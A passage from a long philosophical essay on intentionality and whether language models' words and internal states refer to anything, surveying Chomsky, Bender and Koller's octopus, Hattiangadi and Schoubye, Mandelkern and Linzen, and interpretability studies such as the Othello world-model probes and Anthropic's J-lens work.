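Rosenberg can't give this answer, because he denies that brain states are about anything. He says his book rearranges its readers' neural circuits, replacing disinformation with accurate information, and makes no statements about the world. But information can be accurate only *about* something, so he seems to rely on the aboutness he denies. He might say that "accurate" is a figure of speech for circuits that help people navigate the world. That would be consistent, but false beliefs can help people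 do that too. On that reading, a reader who finds the book's circuits unhelpful has no reason to keep them.

The objection still doesn't prove that aboutness exists. If I say aloud "Nobody is speaking", I refute myself, but there have been times when nobody was speaking. Likewise, there was presumably a time, before there were any animals, when nothing was about anything. Rosenberg could also say that he is borrowing his opponents' way of talking to show that it leads to contradictions. But the objection does show that nobody could have a *reason to believe* that nothing is about anything, because a belief held for a reason is about something. This is a serious problem for Rosenberg, because he wrote his book to persuade people.

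### Chomsky's London

Noam Chomsky doubts that a science of language needs a relation of reference between words and things. In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000) he discusses the word "London". People call London ugly, polluted or unhappy, treating it in turn as buildings, air and inhabitants. If it burned to the ground and were rebuilt fifty miles up the Thames, they could still call it London. Chomsky doubts that the world contains an object with all these properties that a scientist could identify and pair with the word. Similarly, someone can say that the book she is planning will weigh five pounds if she ever writes it, using "book" for both the story she is planning and the paper it will be printed on.

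Chomsky thinks linguists can explain a good deal about meaning without assuming that words refer to things. Anyone who knows English knows that if John persuaded Bill to go, then Bill intended or decided to go, and that someone who paints a house brown normally paints the outside. These facts concern how words connect with one another and with the rest of a speaker's mind. Chomsky holds that people use words to refer to things in all sorts of circumstances, but that the words themselves don't refer. Speaks notes that philosophers who follow Chomsky often deny that expressions have reference at all.

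London is a strange sort of object, but this may only mean that the word refers to something complicated. A university can also move, burn down and be unhappy, yet we have no trouble counting universities. Chomsky's positive claim is more convincing, because linguists do make discoveries like the one about "persuade" without settling what reference is. He says that people refer to things, so he isn't denying intentionality, but he doubts that the natural sciences can explain it. Fodor wanted a science of how mental symbols connect with the world, but Chomsky would leave out that connection and study the rest.

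### Three separate claims

These disagreements are easier to follow if we separate three claims that people often treat as one:

- Intentionality exists: some things are about something.
- Some of it is original: some things have aboutness that they didn't borrow.
- Meaning requires the original kind: nothing could mean anything unless something had aboutness that it didn't borrow.

| | Intentionality exists | Some of it is original | Meaning requires the original kind |
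| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searle | Yes | Yes, and brains produce it | Yes |
| Fodor and Dretske | Yes | Yes, and natural facts explain it | Yes |
| Dennett | Yes | No, unless natural selection counts | No |
| Quine | Only as a useful way of talking | No | No |
| Churchland | Not as beliefs, but brains represent things | Yes, if "original" only means unborrowed | He could go either way |
| Rosenberg | No | No | Yes, so nothing means anything |
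| Chomsky | Yes, in what people do with words | His linguistics doesn't depend on it | Not for the purposes of linguistics |

If intentionality exists and meaning requires the original kind, then some intentionality is original, which is the regress argument again. Anyone who denies that any intentionality is original therefore has to reject one of those two premises. Dennett denies that meaning requires original intentionality, and Rosenberg denies that intentionality exists. Rosenberg and Searle disagree sharply about the mind, but both hold that without original intentionality all our words would mean nothing.

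Even on Searle's view, a road sign can mean "stop" without having original intentionality. So to show that a machine's sentences mean nothing, one would have to show both that the machine has no original intentionality and that its sentences haven't borrowed any meaning from us.

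## Whether the words of language models mean anything

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The network uses the vectors for "the cat sat on the" to compute how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A training program then checks which token came next, "mat", and adjusts the network slightly to make "mat" more probable there. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that the network can then assign a probability to any text. The probability of "the cat sat", for example, is P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat). The computer writes by picking a next token according to the network's probabilities, adding it to the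 text and repeating the process. Companies usually train a chatbot further before releasing it, often on people's ratings of its answers.

A language model may produce the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" without any cat playing a direct part. The question is whether that sentence is about a cat, either in its own right or because people give it meaning, as they do with road signs.

### The octopus

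In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they define form as anything observable about language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

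Bender and Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages along an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict what each person will write. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It manages small talk well, but later the person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here, because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

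This is partly a prediction about behaviour, and it has not held up well for language models. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got no useful advice, but a chatbot in 2026 will usually give some. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) doubt that models understand anything, yet say that models produce extended, novel and appropriate language on a wide range of subjects. They add that accuracy can decline in long conversations. The comparison with the octopus is not quite fair, because it overheard only two people chatting, while models train on a great deal of advice about bears, and many train on pictures too.

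One reason for the models' success is that form carries more information about meaning than one might expect. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a well-known example from 2013. Researchers trained a small network to predict missing words and found that the step from "man" to "woman" in its vectors was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen":

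king − man + woman ≈ queen

Nobody had labelled these words as male or female. The network learned the distinction because it affects which words people write near one another. But this relates words only to other words, and Grindrod accepts that it doesn't explain how "queen" could refer to a queen.

Bender and Koller also claim that the octopus's messages mean nothing to it. Its behaviour can't settle this, because even if it gave excellent advice about the bear, they could still say that the woman on the island supplied the meaning when she read it. By their definition, a model would need, roughly, a relation between form and something outside language. The definition doesn't specify which relations would be enough, so at this point "meaning" is a placeholder, much like Fodor's "right kind" of causal connection.

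### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer a more explicit argument:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models can't plausibly have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

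Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her word meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her hearers reasonably interpreted it otherwise. Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. That gives four readings, and only the speaker's intention seems to determine which is correct.

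These examples would show at most that models can't use ambiguous expressions properly. To extend the argument to all words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that any word could have meant something else under different conventions. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, so a speaker has to follow one set of conventions. She can do this without thinking about them. Sita has two concepts that she expresses with "bat", and if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say the word, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

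Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise. A token may be a fragment such as "ea", so splitting a text into tokens loses information about which units have meanings. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words. If you ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls that the F train goes nearby and says so because she believes it, whereas a model computes which tokens are likely to follow the question. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in a single vector whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment, so nothing in the model could settle which one the word means.

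The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the network starts with. The network then replaces each word's vector with a weighted sum that includes the vectors of the words around it, as Grindrod describes. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that each vector has two numbers, one for animals and one for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "wings" is (2, 0) and "umpire" is (0, 2). With equal weights of one half, "bat" becomes (1.5, 0.5) near "wings" and (0.5, 1.5) near "umpire". Schüle gives the real example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". If a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" with no other text, there may be nothing in the model that settles which kind of bat is meant, though in most conversations there will be.

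Two different vectors aren't yet two concepts, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors is open to infinitely many interpretations. But we could say the same about any set of firing neurons, or about the behaviour of Quine's rabbit-spotters. Something must make one of Sita's concepts about flying mammals, and their argument includes no account of what does. Researchers can therefore test only part of the condition. They can check whether one internal state leads a model to write "bat" when the subject is caves and another when it is cricket, but not whether either state is a *concept* of anything until somebody says what a state needs to be one.

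The same gap appears in what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say about logical words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that a model's words could get their meaning from the roles they play, and this idea is most plausible for "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as "and", giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, without meaning anything. They conclude that a model's "and" means "and" only if the sentences on either side of it express something true or false. This is reasonable, but it still leaves open what the other words mean.

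### Peano, Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the opposite view with the example of a student called Luke. Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a one-sentence article, which wrongly says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. It was Gödel who proved this. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Meanwhile, at the friend's picnic, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the same sentence.

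The ants haven't said anything. Luke has said something false about Peano, rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. So his knowledge or experience of Peano can't be what makes his word refer to Peano. It refers to Peano because Luke got the word from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, through the kind of chain Kripke described.

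Suppose a language model trains on the same article and outputs the same sentence. Critics say that the model has access only to form, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that its training data are forms *with histories*, and that these histories may connect the words to Peano even if the model has no access to them. Luke has no access to the history of the name either. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who spends his life from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange text messages through a screen. If Izzy writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would say that he is talking about Peano, even though he has no other contact with the outside world.

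Izzy's case shows that isolation is not the main obstacle, but he still has human intentions. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since children use names successfully without being able to say anything coherent about reference. They leave open whether a model could have even such a modest intention, or could belong to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. We can therefore check one of their conditions, that the name reached the model through text going back to Peano. They haven't yet given a test for another, that the model belongs to a community of speakers.

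Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that outside facts help determine what a word refers to. They deny that a word's history is enough to fix its reference without an intention to defer to that history. To show how little this intention involves, they retell the story with a reader called Lucy. Reading the web page gives Lucy a concept of Peano. She can combine it with her other concepts, and she is disposed to express the resulting thoughts using his name. If she later calls her pet aardvark Peano, she acquires a second concept, which explains her talk about the aardvark. They say models can't have implicit intentions like these.

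On this description, it is hard to see what the model lacks. Training on the article changes the network, and the change can combine with the effects of other training to make outputs containing "Peano" more likely. If someone tells a chatbot that she has named her aardvark Peano and asks what he should eat, it will recommend insects, so something in the network must distinguish this use of the name from its use for the mathematician. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that this is only a statistical state and not a concept. But they would then be repeating that the model lacks something, when the Peano example was supposed to show what it lacks.

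Their ambiguity argument also has little force here. "Peano" is an unusual name, and in a conversation about logic it could hardly refer to anyone else. The argument works on this sentence only if the sentence could belong to a different language altogether. Few people would raise this possibility about Luke's text message, and it is not clear why we should raise it about a model trained on English.

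### Reference without attitudes

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think theories of meaning have mistaken features of human speakers for requirements of meaning, and that once we remove this bias, reference doesn't require any attitudes. On their principle, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. They compare the information associated with a name to the contents of a file. Much of it may be false, as long as most of it came from the right person.

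This gives a plausible result for a model trained on many texts about Peano. The information about his life and his axioms for arithmetic ultimately comes from him, so "Peano" refers to him in spite of one bad article. The result is less plausible for Luke, whose file contains a single claim. The main source of that claim might well be Gödel's work, which somebody later credited to Peano. If so, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. To avoid this, Cappelen and Dever would have to rely more on the history of the name than on the source of the information.

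Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different problem with names that many people share. Suppose a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information associated with "Muhammad". When a bank's chatbot tells another Muhammad his credit score, the principle implies that the name refers to the boxer. This is a good objection to the principle as it stands, because the principle counts only information from training, and the customer's details arrive later. The principle could be extended to include information from the conversation.

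They also deny that a model has any information to put in a file, because its vectors don't encode the fact that some strings of tokens refer to objects. This requirement seems too demanding, since most people who know that Paris is in France have never considered whether "Paris" refers. Their better point is that not every effect represents its cause. Cappelen and Dever state a condition that a model could meet or fail to meet, but it isn't enough on its own, just as Dretske's theory wasn't in the case of the frog.

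### Copies of meaningful text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's text to the ants' trail, which anyone can treat as a sentence by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the meaning we give the text in this way "ersatz", but think we can still learn from it. If a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal", we take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is the most likely to teach us something. In their view, taking it to mean a baseball bat wouldn't strictly be a misunderstanding.

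Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that models' outputs have real but derived meaning. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, though the photocopier intends nothing. A model does more than copy, but they think it may preserve meaning much as a copier does, because it responds to whether text is intelligible to people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English but quite different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English, so they infer that models respond only to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

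This argument would also make photocopies meaningless, since a photocopier would produce exactly the same marks from a book in the other language. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their example shows that the meaning isn't in the machine alone, but Lederman and Mahowald never claimed that it was. A stronger objection is that models produce sentences nobody has written before, so there is no original for them to copy. But people also understand new sentences from familiar words and grammar. If a model preserves the meanings of words and the ways they combine, its new sentences could have derived meaning too, unlike the ants' trail, which has no such connection with English.

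### The vector grounding problem

A model's internal states may also be about things. Harnad had asked how symbols could mean something without an outside interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about vectors, and separate five things that people call "grounding":

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about.
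- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with sensory or motor representations.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words or representations, for example by inference.
- Communicative grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects it with a store of knowledge.

Only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. We could link a word to a mental image, a thousand other words and an encyclopedia, and still ask what connects any of these to the world. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

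Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set out two conditions for solving the problem. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying that information was useful. The conditions combine Dretske's idea about information with Millikan's about function.

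Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can easily meet the first condition. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so it carries information about the world, and most of us know about quarks and ancient cities in the same indirect way. The second condition is harder to meet, because training a model to predict text seems to give its states the function of predicting text. Here they rely mainly on the further training that companies give chatbots. If raters reward accurate answers, this training preserves the states that help the model produce such answers, and their accuracy depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, since a model that predicts moves in a board game does better if it has states that track where the pieces are.

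Adding a camera or a robot body is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to be about things in the world. A model trained only on text might represent Peano, and a model that takes in pictures might represent only patterns of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a text-only model would understand anything or have a mind.

Grindrod objects that the further training is too minor to give a model intentionality. Models such as GPT-3 produced impressive text without that training. Schüle likewise thinks it mainly controls a model's output and changes its internal representations little. But a small change can give something a function. A column of mercury may become a thermometer when someone marks a scale beside it, regardless of how impressive it looked before. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say the further training has become more important since they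 first wrote.

The raters pose a more serious difficulty. Suppose they have all read Luke's article. They will then reward a model for saying that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Millikan can say that the frog's state is about food because a pellet doesn't nourish the frog, but a false answer that the raters believe earns a model the same reward as a true one they recognize. The training may therefore give the model's states the function of tracking what raters believe rather than what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that raters are usually right and that their approval normally depends on the facts. The problem is also smaller when a computer can check the answers, as it can for a sum or a chess move.

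*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models might be just as successful without referential grounding. If so, their success would not be evidence that they have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it matters why training preserved a state, so further evidence could come from finding that out. They accept that the content of such states might not match any human concept. For example, a state that leads a model to write "Peano" might track a feature of text that helps with prediction but that we have no word for.

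They state their condition for intentionality more fully than the other writers do. In a comment on their post, Wolfgang Stegemann writes that meaning is a matter of intentionality, which causal relations alone can't capture, and that "Adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle." He may be right, but he gives no condition that a brain meets and a model doesn't, and a brain is causally complex too.

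### Words without a mind behind them

Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to look for meaning inside the model, because a theory of how brain states come to be about things is the wrong one for a system that deals only with language. On this view, we should ask what it takes to use a word of an existing language, which may be much easier than having a thought.

Grindrod first adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognize the person named, and they add to the information associated with the name. Consumers only pick up that information, as everyone now does with Aristotle. Models can be consumers, since they have absorbed a good deal of what people say about Aristotle, but they are never producers. Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice of using the name, a requirement Grindrod leaves out.

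His other account comes from Millikan, who holds that words and kinds of sentence have lineages, as hearts do. People keep using a kind of sentence because it does something for both speaker and hearer. The function of a statement, for example, is to give the hearer a true belief. It does this by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar, and this gives it conditions under which it is true. A particular statement can have this function whatever is going on in the speaker. If a model's "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" belongs to the lineage, it is about Peano and is false.

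An occurrence of a word belongs to the lineage if the word's function helps explain why it has occurred again. The function doesn't help explain the ants' trail, which is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks it does help explain a model's output, because training has made the model sensitive to the purposes for which people use each word. He says this isn't true of a program that picks each word by looking only at the one before it, because its analysis is too shallow.

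This last distinction is hard to draw. The crude program also repeats words only because people found them useful and wrote them down, so the words' function helps explain its output too. If depth of analysis matters, Grindrod needs to say how much is enough. He could instead accept that the crude program's words have meanings even though its sentences rarely make sense, which doesn't seem like much of a problem. He also admits that his account of words such as "that" needs more work. Other accounts of what these words refer to often appeal to gestures or tone of voice, which a model doesn't have.

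In September 2026 Freire and colleagues objected that, even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to models, it doesn't show whether models perform the mapping "intentionally", and so can't justify crediting them with mental properties. They describe Grindrod as relying on a mapping between a model's *internal states* and the world, but the mapping he takes from Millikan is between a *sentence* and the world. He already accepts their conclusion, because he was trying to show that a model's sentences can mean something even if it has no mental states. The word "intentionally" also blurs the difference between being about something and acting on purpose.

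Grindrod gives a condition for the intentionality of *words*, and models plausibly meet it. Freire and colleagues, however, want evidence that models have the intentionality of *minds*. They say such a claim needs independent theoretical and empirical support, but they don't say what would count as support. Until they do, "intentionality" is a placeholder in their objection.

### Referential profiles

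In June 2026 the physicist Joo Yull Rhee argued that describing words as "hooking onto" things makes reference look too much like a line between one word and one object. Rhee accepts that words can inherit reference from the people who used them before. But a chain of earlier uses going back to Paris doesn't explain how a model brings up the right information when someone mentions Paris, Texas.

We also can't see what connects another person's mind to Paris, so we judge whether she is talking about Paris from what she does. She can tell it from other places, explain how it relates to them, accept corrections and return to the subject later. Rhee calls the structure behind these abilities a referential profile. In people it includes memories, perceptions and feelings as well as descriptions and habits of use. A model has only the traces that people's dealings with the world have left in language,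 which training turns into numerical relations. Rhee concludes that models may have a "derivative" form of reference, but denies that this amounts to understanding.

Luke has almost no profile for Peano but refers to him anyway, which is a problem for Rhee's condition as a theory of what reference *is*. The condition works better as an account of how well someone refers. If Luke's friend tells him that Gödel proved the theorem, Luke can drop the false claim and go on talking about Peano. We can give a chatbot the same correction and see whether it keeps the two men apart for the rest of the conversation. So we can test Rhee's condition, though models will meet it to different degrees and Rhee's introduction gives no threshold for passing. A sceptic could also accept all the results and say that "derivative" reference is what everyone already called derived intentionality.

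### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is concerned with whether a model can be responsible for what it outputs. Keshet's argument, also from June 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something can be morally responsible.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to treat one's actions as one's own.
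3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, where responsibility is concerned.
4. Language models have neither of the things that commitment requires, and so lack free will in this sense.
5. So they aren't morally responsible for anything.

The title refers to the way a computer picks each token. Suppose that after "The incompleteness of arithmetic was proved by" a model gives "Gödel" a probability of 0.7 and "Peano" 0.2. If the computer always takes the most probable token, it will write "Gödel" every time. If it samples, it will write "Peano" about one time in five. Keshet argues that this randomness doesn't resemble choice, because it doesn't make anyone the author of anything, while a person who chooses freely acts for reasons and regards the act as her own.

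This is right about sampling, but sampling is the last step. Whether anything like a reason affects the outcome depends on how the network arrived at 0.7 and 0.2. Keshet says the network relies on statistical patterns and doesn't evaluate reasons, even when a model first writes out intermediate steps. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that the computer samples.

Keshet largely follows Searle on intrinsic intentionality, describing it as aboutness that is "inherent to a system itself" and has meaning for the subject. This defines the term but gives no way to tell whether something has intrinsic intentionality. When a functionalist suggests that the right organization might be enough, Keshet replies that matching our inputs and outputs doesn't establish that a system's states are meaningful for it. Keshet doesn't say what would establish this, so in this argument the term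 is a placeholder for an explanation that hasn't been given.

The other requirement is easier to test. Keshet says that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. We can show a chatbot both outputs and see whether it can reconcile them. If it explained the difference well and kept to that explanation afterwards, Keshet would probably say that it was only simulating commitment, but it would still have passed the test he described.

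Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, a model's sentences may still have meanings. A railway timetable makes no commitments and can't be blamed, but passengers can read in it that a train leaves at nine, which is false if the train leaves at ten.

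## What the insides of language models show about reference

Most of the arguments about Peano and the octopus start from what a model writes or how companies train it, but researchers can also study what happens inside it. As a model processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can record these numbers, change some of them and let the calculation continue. What such experiments can show about aboutness depends on what an internal state must be like to represent something.

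### Conditions on a state

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a system that performs a task on some inputs, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical. She suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property of those inputs if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
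- Misrepresentation: the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Suppose a network wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation can be right only if some internal state of the network incorrectly represents the word's part of speech.

Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property:

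I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activations h. If half the words in a test are nouns, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the activations let us classify each word with 90 per cent reliability, about 0.47 bits remain, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits. Carrying information in this sense is a much weaker requirement than Dretske's, which was a probability of exactly 1.

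Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to count as a representation. The state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing the behaviour. Behaviour can be robust without being successful. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Yetman has no separate condition about misrepresentation, and leaves open whether a model's states represent the world or only features of text.

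Harding also sets that question aside, since the researcher chooses the task and the property. A state could therefore meet all three of her conditions for "noun" without being about anything outside language.

### Probes and interventions

To test for information, researchers train a second, much smaller program called a probe:

1. They choose a property and collect inputs for which they know the right answer.
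2. They run the inputs through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. They train the probe to predict the answers from the activations alone.
4. They test it on inputs that it didn't see in training.
5. They repeat the procedure on a network with random settings, to see how much a probe can extract without any help from what the network learned.

The simplest probes are linear, meaning they only add up the activations with fixed weights. A more powerful probe may find more, but it may also be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the activations.

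A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations and check that the output changes in a way that fits the property. Suppose a network is given "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99 per cent to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If an intervention removes the information about singular and plural, the probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. If the network switches to "was" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else.

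Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake made by the network. Researchers change the activations for "waltzes" so that probes classify it as a noun, then check whether the network becomes more inclined to accept the sentence containing it. They also have to check that they haven't altered other properties, because the same activations carry information about many things. They can't check every property, so the evidence is always a matter of degree.

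### A board the network never saw

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network given only lists of moves would come to represent the board.

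Researchers trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games of Othello, each written as a sequence of squares. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. Its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It could hardly have memorized the games, because another network had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent even though its training games used only three of the four possible opening moves.

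A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe detected a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered position, so the network can't have copied its answers from games it had seen. The average in those cases was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 when the activations were left alone.

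Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

A simplified example shows why a linear probe fails here. Let *s* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *s* × *t* is +1, which a linear probe can't detect because it can add *s* and *t* but can't multiply them. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to over 99 per cent. They could then change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer.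 These edits left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier, more complicated method.

They also found that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identifies the legal moves in a layer before the full board becomes readable, and it does this more often as the game goes on. It may have a shortcut when few empty squares are left. But interventions on the board still worked in the endgame, so the network was still using it.

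### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the real world, rather than of an Othello board, in Llama-2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the locations of places the probe hadn't been trained on (R² = 0.911). Another probe predicted when historical figures had died, with an R² of 0.835.

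But the network may represent only which country a place is in. The probe is trained on the researchers' coordinates, so it could learn where each country is and put every French town in the middle of France, even if the network itself contained no map.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of a probe's training data, repeating this for different countries. For each place in the missing country, they measured the fraction of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the country and 0.164 when it hadn't. Probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into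 our coordinates. They couldn't rule out that the model instead has a set of simpler markers for regions that cross national borders.

The map was also patchy. For places in New York City the R² was only 0.359, and when the probe was trained without a whole borough, its error rose to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing. Putting ten random tokens before a name also made the readings worse. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that track location or date, and report that interventions on them provide strong evidence that the model uses these features. Without such interventions, a good probe would show only that someone could use the activations as a map.

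### A sport nobody had named yet

The most detailed recent work is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, doesn't need a set of labelled examples. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final activations, at that point in the text and later, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

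J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The network has a fixed way of turning its final activations into scores for words. Combining this with J gives a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "rugby" makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that word at some point.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they reran the prompt and swapped the amounts of activation along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, similar swaps moved the new item from outside the model's ten most likely answers into the top five 88 per cent of the time.

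A state about rugby might produce the answer equally well without using the J-lens directions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations when the model was about to reply to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split the result into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a part containing everything else. The first part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the total variance, but when they gave both parts the same strength, swaps using the first succeeded 59 per cent of the time and swaps using the second only 5 per cent. Even this small effect disappeared when they stopped the second part from influencing the J-lens directions at later layers.

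The lens can also pick up things that the model isn't about to write. In one test, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven" at successive layers. In another test, the model supplied an adjective where a passage called for one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the readings only when the question was about the part of speech. So a state can affect what a model does without the model being ready to name it.

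According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in this way, the model can use it to retrieve the capital, the currency or the continent. This is some evidence that a single state serves many purposes, as a person's concept of France does. When the researchers blocked all such states, the model still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

These are the company's own results about its own models, though it invited comments from outside experts. They included the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the brain had inspired much of the work and who commented in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The report changed partly in response to their queries, which is more like careful refereeing than independent replication. The basic lens also works only for concepts that are a single token, so it can't directly read a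 name that the model splits into several tokens.

### From concepts to beliefs

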